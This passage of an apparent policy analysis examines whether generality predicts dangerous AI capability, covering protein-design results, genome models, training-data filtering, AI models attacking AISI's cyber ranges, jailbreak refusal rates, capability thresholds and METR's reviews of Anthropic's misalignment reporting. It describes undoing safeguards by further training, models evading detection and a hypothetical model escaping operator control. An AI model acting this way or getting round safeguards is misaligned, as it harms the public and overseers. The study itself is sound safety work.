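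*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar result from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Expert teams had 16 hours to complete demanding research tasks with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the less capable Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold.

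These comparisons involve few models, and the newer model in each pair is better at nearly everything. Release date could account for much of the pattern. Suppose general scores and hacking scores each correlate at 0.9 with a model's release date, and at 0.85 with each other. Among models of the same age, the remaining correlation is:

(0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.04 / 0.19 ≈ 0.21

A general score would then separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one, but it would be little help to a regulator in judging which of this year's models is best at hacking. The real drop may be smaller, since most of Krakauer's general factor remained when he removed the trend over time.

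Even a strong correlation among models of the same age would leave exceptions. If general and dangerous capability correlated at 0.8 and both followed a bell curve, about 5% of models with exactly average general capability would be at least one standard deviation above average in dangerous capability.

Refusals make the correlation harder to measure. In tests of another unreleased model, SecureBio found that two of the strongest competitors, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two biology tests. A model that refuses 60% of the questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly gets a raw score of 32%, which understates its capability. SecureBio corrects for this by scoring only the questions that a model answers, but this would overstate the model's capability if it refused mostly the hardest ones.

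### Specialist work by a general model

Protein design shows how a general-purpose model can take over a specialised model's work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can attach to. Researchers have usually relied on specialised models to propose new shapes and find sequences that will fold into them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could do both tasks with reasoning and ordinary computer code.

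The main laboratory test used small proteins designed to attach to one of five human proteins. A partner company made 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) attached to their targets. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that every target had at least one success, although one target accounted for 18 of the 35.

Comparisons with specialised models gave mixed results. The table combines figures from Faisal and from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

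| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing small proteins that attach to a target (laboratory) | GPT-6.2: 10.9% | RFdiffusion: 19% |
| Designing a protein around a required feature (computer test) | Internal OpenAI model: 43.7% | RFdiffusion: 27.8% |
| Predicting how a molecule fits into a protein (computer test) | GPT-6.2: 93% | DiffDock-L: 50% |
| Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence (0 to 1) | Internal OpenAI model: 0.38 | ESMFold2: 0.93 |

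The 19% comes from the earlier paper that introduced RFdiffusion, so the two models were not tested under the same conditions. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models may have memorised some of the structures in the computer tests, because those structures were public.

The general model did only part of the work in the main laboratory test. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, a specialised model chose the amino-acid sequences, and two others selected the candidates worth making. In a later experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned parts of existing antibodies, and about two thirds of the redesigned antibodies still attached to their targets. Attaching to a target is only a first step towards a useful medicine, and OpenAI has not published data on potency or toxicity.

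The Japanese news site らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 can design proteins without a specialized model. OpenAI's explanation, based on what the models wrote as they worked, is that they combine knowledge from mathematics and several sciences. If that is right, breadth helped produce the skill, and a regulator can't assume that a general model lacks a specialist's abilities just because nobody trained it as a specialist. This evidence is indirect. A firmer test would be to remove most of the physics from the training data, for example, and see whether a model trained on the rest designed worse proteins.

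General models can also run specialised ones. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol was good at reproducing published biological AI tools and at multi-step protein design. A person who could not operate such a tool might ask a general model to do it. Testing either model alone could then underestimate the danger, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of two models used together.

### Narrow models of biology

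Biological design models learn from DNA or protein data much as language models learn from text. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released one of the largest, Evo 2, in 2025 and published its weights. The biggest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from organisms of every major kind. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and write new stretches of DNA.

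Treating each letter as a token, the usual formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Evo 2 was trained with about 22 times the compute of the European Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. It still doesn't meet the Commission's criterion, because it produces DNA sequences rather than language, images or video. It would also fail the preliminary check in Burden and colleagues' generality test, since it can't take instructions for varied tasks. The repealed American threshold for models trained on biological sequences would have covered it.

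*The Case for ESM3* argued that a protein model is general within biology, and one could argue the same of Evo 2, which can work with the DNA of bacteria, plants and people. The Commission could place such models in the upper tier if it accepted this argument, but otherwise it could not designate Evo 2, however dangerous the model proved to be.

As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, and the model performs poorly on those viruses. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) partly restored the missing predictive ability by training the model further. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't stop other people from doing the same.

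Narrow models have helped to design working viruses. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked in the laboratory. The researchers were experts with a well-equipped laboratory, and they started from a natural virus that biologists have studied for decades. Their success shows that a model that cannot use human language can do an important part of the design work, but not that an untrained person could use one to cause harm.

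Most biological models probably pose much less risk. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools for potential misuse. It placed 13 in its highest category, and eight of those were fully open. A law that covered all 57 would therefore include 44 tools rated below the highest category, while a generality test could miss all 13 in that category.

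The hypothetical virus designer in the first section thus exaggerates a real type of model. Current tools of this type solve one part of a problem and leave the rest to the user, so the danger comes mostly from people with training. General models may allow less-trained people to use these tools, by explaining them or operating them. This gives regulators a reason to worry about general models, but it also makes the narrow ones more dangerous than they would be alone.

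### Removing a subject from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built something close to the filtered assistant from the first section. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on all the text. For others, a program first flagged documents containing certain technical terms, and a classifier then removed the flagged documents that seemed useful for creating a biological threat.

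The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about hazardous biology, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this retraining as models given safeguards only after their main training.

Both kinds of model were trained with about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and performed about equally well on general tests. A compute threshold, a test of breadth and a composite benchmark score would therefore classify them the same way, although only one kind knew much about hazardous biology. The researchers changed the data and kept the rest of the training nearly the same, so the result is much better evidence about cause than a correlation across existing models. At least in a model of this size, good general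 performance does not require hazardous biological knowledge.

Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. A model that guesses would get 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the knowledge that the test could detect:

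(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The original model scored less than nine percentage points above guessing, which left little knowledge to remove. General performance again stayed about the same.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use hazardous information that appeared in its prompt, as it might after a web search. Their models were also tiny by present standards. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology, and OpenAI's account of its protein designs makes this more plausible. Nobody has shown that filtering would keep hazardous knowledge out of a frontier model.

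The method also works better for some subjects than others. A developer can remove many documents about dangerous viruses and still have a model that writes good contracts. Removing everything useful for hacking would also remove much of what a model needs to know about networks, operating systems and programming errors. A model has to understand a security flaw to repair it, so it would be hard to build one that is excellent at programming but very bad at attacking software.

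### Mythos Preview and the trend in hacking

A dangerous skill may also improve suddenly. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new general model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's ability to attack software "a step-change over previous frontier models". They were most concerned that it could turn individual flaws into usable components and combine them into a complete attack.

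Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this judgment against public evidence. It built one index from about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and drew a straight line through the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

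Epoch AI found two reasons why some observers had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, instead of the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, and the gap became visible when researchers published harder tests.

The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker than the evidence on exploiting them. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, including companies that used Mythos Preview to check their software. The counts were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder.

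Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The program's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this work lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter than in finding flaws.

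The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also called Mythos Preview a step up, but noted that performance in the field "was already rapidly improving". Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin gave a 50% chance that people had exaggerated the model's abilities. He added that society's response should depend on what a model can do, not on how far it exceeds its predecessors, and that practical effects can change suddenly even when progress on a graph is steady.

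Epoch AI's line shows the past trend in hacking scores alone, so Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over that trend does not show that its hacking ability rose faster than its general capability. If the model was equally far ahead in mathematics, law and science, its general and dangerous capabilities rose quickly together. Showing that hacking had improved faster would require plotting the same models' general scores over the same period and comparing the two jumps.

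The result still matters for a regulator that tries to predict danger from how much time has passed. Hobbhahn and colleagues would update their test of high-impact capabilities every six months. A jump worth seven months of progress could make a threshold based on the expected trend outdated before the next review.

Leading models also differ widely on some hard tests. On one that requires a complete attack, Epoch AI lists success rates of 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. Counting only complete attacks exaggerates differences in the underlying skill, but all four are general-purpose models, and a regulator who knew only that could not have predicted which result each would get.

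### Shared skills and shared causes

General and dangerous capability could rise together for several reasons, and the reason affects how far a regulator can rely on the pattern. One is that both may depend on the same underlying abilities, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world. The ability to understand code and recover from failures helps a model both build software and break into it, so better programming models will usually be better at hacking, whatever their developers intend.

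In the "contingent" world, separate skills improve together only because of how developers train models. Training a larger model on more of the internet makes it better at both virology and French poetry, but the filtering experiments suggest that a developer can remove the virology and keep the poetry.

A company that sells software-security tools may also deliberately train its model on hacking problems, so the model's hacking would improve faster than its other skills. A company could do the same with biology, and average benchmark scores might change too little for anyone to notice.

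The evidence on cybersecurity fits the idea of shared skills fairly well, because so much of the work is programming. Knowledge of particular facts matters more in biology, and developers have more room to separate out the dangerous part. A regulator might therefore treat a high general score as a stronger warning about hacking than about biological weapons. The protein results make this distinction less certain, since they suggest that reasoning and code can replace some specialised training in biology too.

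*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), one of the six expert studies for the Joint Research Centre, concludes that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Vanschoren would consider both general capability and results on tests for specific harms when deciding which models belong in the AI Act's upper tier. To save money, he would first give every general-purpose model cheap tests of general capability, with some early checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a threshold, raised concerns in those checks or had uses in sensitive areas would face the more expensive tests.

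This screening order works if danger usually comes with general capability, but it can miss models that are dangerous without being generally capable. A modest language model with unusual knowledge of one hazardous subject could be exempted at the first stage, before anyone tested that knowledge. Evo 2 would not be screened at all, because Vanschoren's proposal applies only to general-purpose models.

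### One model with two sets of safeguards

Two products can have the same capabilities and still pose different risks to the public. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, both built on the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable had the weaker Opus 4.8 answer requests on some sensitive topics, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it at first to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies.

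Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The two have the same breadth, training compute and underlying abilities, so a trigger based on any of these properties has to treat them alike.

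That is the right answer for some dangers, such as theft of the model's weights, because a thief could ignore either product's filters. But if the filters work, an ordinary customer who wants help attacking a hospital's network should get much less from Fable than from Mythos. A vetted hospital engineer may need Mythos to find the network's weakness before an attacker does.

The difference between the products can also change after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic changed Fable 5's filter to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because it had stopped too much harmless work. The filter continued to block research with obvious potential for harm, such as work in virology and toxicology. The model was no more general or capable than in July, but its users could get more help with biology.

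### Harms that need breadth and harms that need depth

Generality matters most when the harm requires many different abilities, and loss of control is the clearest case. A model that acted against its operators' wishes for weeks would have to plan, write software, obtain money or computing power, deal with people and recover from unexpected failures. Being very good at one of these would not make up for being very bad at another.

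Suppose such a plan has ten kinds of step, and the model must succeed at all of them. With a 95% chance at each, it would complete the plan about 60% of the time. If its chance at one step fell to 20%, it would complete the plan only about 13% of the time. A narrow model with no ability in one essential area would fail every time, unless a person or another model filled the gap.

Vanschoren mentions one existing measure for this risk, the length of task that an AI agent can complete on its own with a 50% success rate. The evaluation group METR expresses this length as the time a skilled person would need, and found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which implies a roughly elevenfold increase in two years. But METR based the measure mainly on software tasks, so it shows how long an agent can work on a task better than how many kinds of task it can do. An agent that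 can work for days on code might still be unable to run a business or deceive an employee.

Causing other harms takes a much narrower range of abilities. The table gives a rough division, and people or additional tools could supply any ability the model lacks.

| Possible harm | What the model needs | Need for breadth |
|---|---|---|
| An expert uses a model to design a more dangerous pathogen | Deep knowledge of one part of biology | Low |
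| A model guides an untrained person through biological work | Biology, clear explanation and help with practical problems | Moderate |
| A model writes an attack on a known software flaw | Deep skill in programming and security | Low |
| A model attacks a whole organisation without help | Hacking, planning and adapting to surprises | Moderate |
| A model escapes human control and keeps operating | Many technical and social abilities, over a long period | High |

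The boundary between the rows depends on the user's skills. A biologist can supply the laboratory skills that a narrow design tool lacks, and an experienced hacker can link several attacks that a model has written separately. An untrained user can contribute less, so a model has to do more kinds of work before that user becomes dangerous.

Breadth alone is not enough to cause any of these harms. A household assistant that can do a thousand easy things would fail at the first hard step in the last row. Loss of control requires both breadth and a high level of performance, so evaluators would have to test both how many tasks a model can do and how difficult those tasks are.

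## Testing for dangerous capability directly

Breadth, training compute and average benchmark scores are indirect signs of danger. A law could instead use a capability evaluation, which tests for the dangerous ability itself, and require safeguards for any model that demonstrates it. This trigger could cover a virus-design model that cannot write a sentence and leave out a strong general assistant with no ability in virology. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions and found no prohibition that takes effect at a specified level of capability, so the working examples come mainly from developers' own safety policies.

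### From a threat model to a decision

An evaluator starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it and what currently stops them. Suppose the threat is a person with some laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous microbe. Published papers describe the general method, but this person cannot work out why an experiment has failed. The evaluator therefore sets the capability threshold at the point where a model can reliably diagnose such failures for a user with that training.

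Evaluators can't safely test a model's skill with a dangerous microbe by using the microbe itself, so they need a proxy task that requires the same skill, such as rescuing a failed experiment on a harmless species. A poor proxy can make the test uninformative. The UK's AISI changed its cybersecurity tests for this reason, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). The institute first adapted public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. These were simpler than real attacks and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI then began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI model must attack in many steps, and chose their features to match its risk models.

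Before scoring the model, the evaluator has to bring out its full ability. This step, called elicitation, can include switching off refusals, supplying software tools, rewording the instructions and giving the model more time. The aim is to match what a determined user could achieve, since someone who wants to do harm will keep trying if the first request fails.

Someone still has to make a decision based on the score, and the evidence is often ambiguous. Suppose 40 volunteers attempt the harmless experiment with the model's help and 40 with only a search engine. Twelve in the first group succeed and six in the second, so the model appears to raise the success rate from 15% to 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the model may have given no help, or it may have tripled the success rate. With 400 people in each group and the same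 success rates, the interval would narrow to between 9 and 21 points, but the evaluator would need 800 volunteers and laboratory space for all of them.

Given these 18 successes, the developer could release the model unchanged under a policy that requires safeguards only after proof of danger, but would have to add safeguards if the policy required them unless the developer could rule out the danger.

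### Thresholds in company frameworks and the EU's code

The table gives one threshold from each of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The last row comes from the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025.

| Framework | Threshold | What follows |
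|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Critical" for cybersecurity | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Anthropic, AI research | AI doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI helped | Anthropic assesses the risk and its safeguards in a risk report |
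| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security, and a review of the safety argument before release |
| EU Code of Practice | For each systemic risk, the provider defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached | The provider may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin |

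None of these thresholds is defined by breadth or compute, although the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models in the AI Act's upper tier, which is itself based on compute and generality. Under the chapter, each provider must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The provider decides how capable a model must be to reach each risk tier. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a provider a recognised way to meet its duties under Article 55. The Act therefore requires an evaluation but relies largely on thresholds set by the company being evaluated.

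The thresholds also use words that need judgement, such as "hardened", "many" and "severe". These words relate more closely to the harm than "significant generality" does, but they are no easier for an evaluator to judge from a score.

OpenAI dealt with this uncertainty by using the stricter of the two decision rules. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said the model's preliminary test results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

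The higher rating led to stronger safeguards. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also made Astra more cautious with accounts the company considers high-risk.

A capability threshold protects people only if the safeguards attached to it run. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters failed to run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The company disclosed the failure in its August risk report. Its capability tests had worked, but for eleven months nobody checked whether the resulting filters covered all the traffic.

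### The December 2026 cyber-range study

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a test on Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the computer network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's earlier ranges all contained a planted weakness. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose of the test was to find out whether a model can discover and use a way into a carefully designed network when nobody has deliberately left one open.

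*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network, which AISI built with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system of accounts. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on individual machines and a dedicated computer for administrators.

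The models started on a computer with standard security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but without the network's login details. They had to obtain a scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account, which would give them control of its Windows machines. AISI gave them this goal but no information about how to reach it. It switched off their cyber safeguards. It also isolated the range from the internet, unlike in a July test in which a model's actions reached a real software developer.

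The study covered three OpenAI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
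| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts, though twelve successes don't prove that it would always succeed.

The costs cover only the use of the models. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, so a regulator building its own test would probably spend far more on preparing it than on running it. The regulator might also need to build a new test soon afterwards. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

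Both Astra models did original research during the attacks. They formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the change since then as a rapid advance, although the institute can't quantify how much harder the new range is.

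All three models are general-purpose, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, only months before the test. A rule triggered by generality would have treated them alike, even though the test separated them completely.

### Does the result justify a "Critical" rating?

AISI believes its findings support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the findings bear on one of the two alternative criteria for the Critical level. That criterion requires a model to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only the general goal. Zero Energy matches this criterion closely. The findings provide much less evidence on the other criterion, which concerns unknown flaws in many real critical systems, because they come from a single invented network.

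The answer also depends on what counts as hardened. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model separately, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a variety of targets but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI's range follows many good defensive practices, and the same model succeeded there in every completed run. The two organisations used different targets and may have elicited the model's abilities differently. A regulator that had seen only Irregular's result might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was below the Critical level, but would have concluded the opposite from AISI's result alone.

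OpenAI's decision rule made this disagreement less important, because the company only had to decide whether it could rule out the Critical level. After AISI's study, it would be hard to argue that OpenAI could rule it out.

### A network without defenders

Zero Energy had automatic security software but no staff watching for intruders and no one, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or done serious damage in a live network. Irregular's results are a reason not to assume they would have avoided detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's individual tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model.

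Speed would also have mattered if the range had defenders. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance of noticing and stopping an attack in each hour. An attack that takes 15.4 hours would finish before being stopped about 20% of the time (0.9^15.4 ≈ 0.20), and one that takes 42.6 hours about 1% of the time. The two Astra models had the same perfect score on the undefended range, but under this assumption the faster one, GPT-6.2 Astra, would be far more dangerous. The real chance of detection could be much higher or lower, and would also depend on how quietly the model worked.

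Other features of the range probably made the task easier. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models make their connections look internal, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says this amounted to starting with a foothold in the network, so the test is better evidence of what the models can do after a break-in than of whether they can break in. The next version will test starting from outside and from inside the network separately.

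The range was also smaller than most companies' networks, and it lacked their cloud services, real users and old, forgotten machines. An attacker in a real network would have more to search through but also more mistakes to exploit.

AISI nevertheless describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved its performance. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though human attackers with AI help are likely to be the first threat many companies face.

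### Who judges the result

AISI is a government body, but developers make most decisions about whether their own models have crossed a threshold. Two reviews by the evaluation group METR show how much an outside evaluator's judgement can depend on what the developer lets them see.

In its August 2026 risk report, which covered its models up to mid-July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its methods in response to Anthropic's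 comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. Agreement with a low rating can therefore hide serious doubts about the evidence for it, and those doubts matter more as models become more capable.

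METR had much more access for its November review of another part of the same report, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data and the private version of the report, and METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything important to METR's findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

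Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The reviews covered different risks, so the extra access may not explain all the difference between them. But that access let METR challenge the company's judgement about a specific threshold, which would have been difficult from the report alone.

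Access does not give a reviewer any authority. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also criticises Anthropic's February 2026 report, concluding that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, was very low. METR could publish that conclusion but could not make Anthropic act on it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and power to hold Anthropic to account. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators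 place inside banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

METR's published criticism is some evidence that it does not simply endorse what Anthropic writes. METR also doesn't depend on a single company for access, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But all four did so voluntarily. If its small staff can do the work, the European Commission has a stronger position under the AI Act, because it can evaluate an upper-tier model itself and fine a provider that refuses access.

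### Late results and false reassurance

The result of a capability evaluation comes after the developer has paid for the training run and often after its staff have begun to use the model. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card, its report on safety testing, on 17 November. If AISI had found a new danger, OpenAI would have had to respond within four days or delay the release. The public learned of AISI's results two weeks later.

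Developers can reduce the delay by testing earlier. The Code of Practice requires lighter evaluations at chosen points during development, and OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use a model internally. An unfinished model may lack abilities that later training adds, so an early test can reveal dangerous abilities but can't rule them out in the finished model. Compute therefore remains a useful first filter for deciding who has to test.

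Weak elicitation is a more serious problem because it can make a dangerous model look safe. In its April tests, AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million tokens to save money, it would have recorded at least half of Astra's runs as failures instead of a perfect score. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

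Even with good elicitation, a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, it would fail 12 attempts in a row about 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). An evaluator would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker who made 100 attempts would expect about five successes. At $168 each, the 100 attempts would cost $16,800, which is little compared with what a criminal could earn from one large company.

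Tests can also become too easy to be informative. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had become saturated, and that the company kept its "low" rating for that risk with less confidence than before. If the threshold is higher than the hardest task can measure, the company has to rely on internal data, staff opinions and forecasts, which outsiders can't easily reproduce.

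Finally, evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. Zero Energy partly avoids this limitation because AISI did not plan the attack route, and the models found routes that its designers had not foreseen. But AISI still chose the goal, and breaking into the network would not show how well a model could manipulate voters or help a biologist.

Generality has some value as a trigger for wider testing and for monitoring after release, because a general model has so many possible uses that evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous one. But it does little to predict the result of any one test. The practical difficulty with a narrow model is that evaluators can't reuse the tests for language models and have to build one for that type of model.

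### Testing less and moving the threshold

A developer that wants to avoid expensive safeguards or a delayed release can choose an easy proxy task, give the model few attempts, test it without turning off its refusals, or test an early version. Each choice may have an innocent explanation, such as a limited budget. Readers can't tell from a published score of 20% whether another week of work would have raised it to 60%.

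Developers sometimes choose the higher rating. OpenAI applied its Critical level to GPT-6 Astra without proof that the model had reached it. Developers can also have a commercial reason to give a high rating, because it can help sell a restricted version to security professionals. OpenAI offers approved customers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two since the previous report, one for AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. An update may correct a definition that proved impossible to measure, or postpone a duty the company doesn't want, and readers can't tell which from the timing alone.

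*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that its model is safe. Calvin also criticised the company for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on its internal use of models. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

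Flexibility helps when nobody yet knows how to write a good threshold, because a company tied to a bad one would spend money on the wrong safeguards. But a threshold doesn't constrain a developer much if the developer can rewrite it as its models approach it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and a clause like this lets the least careful developer influence the standards of the others.

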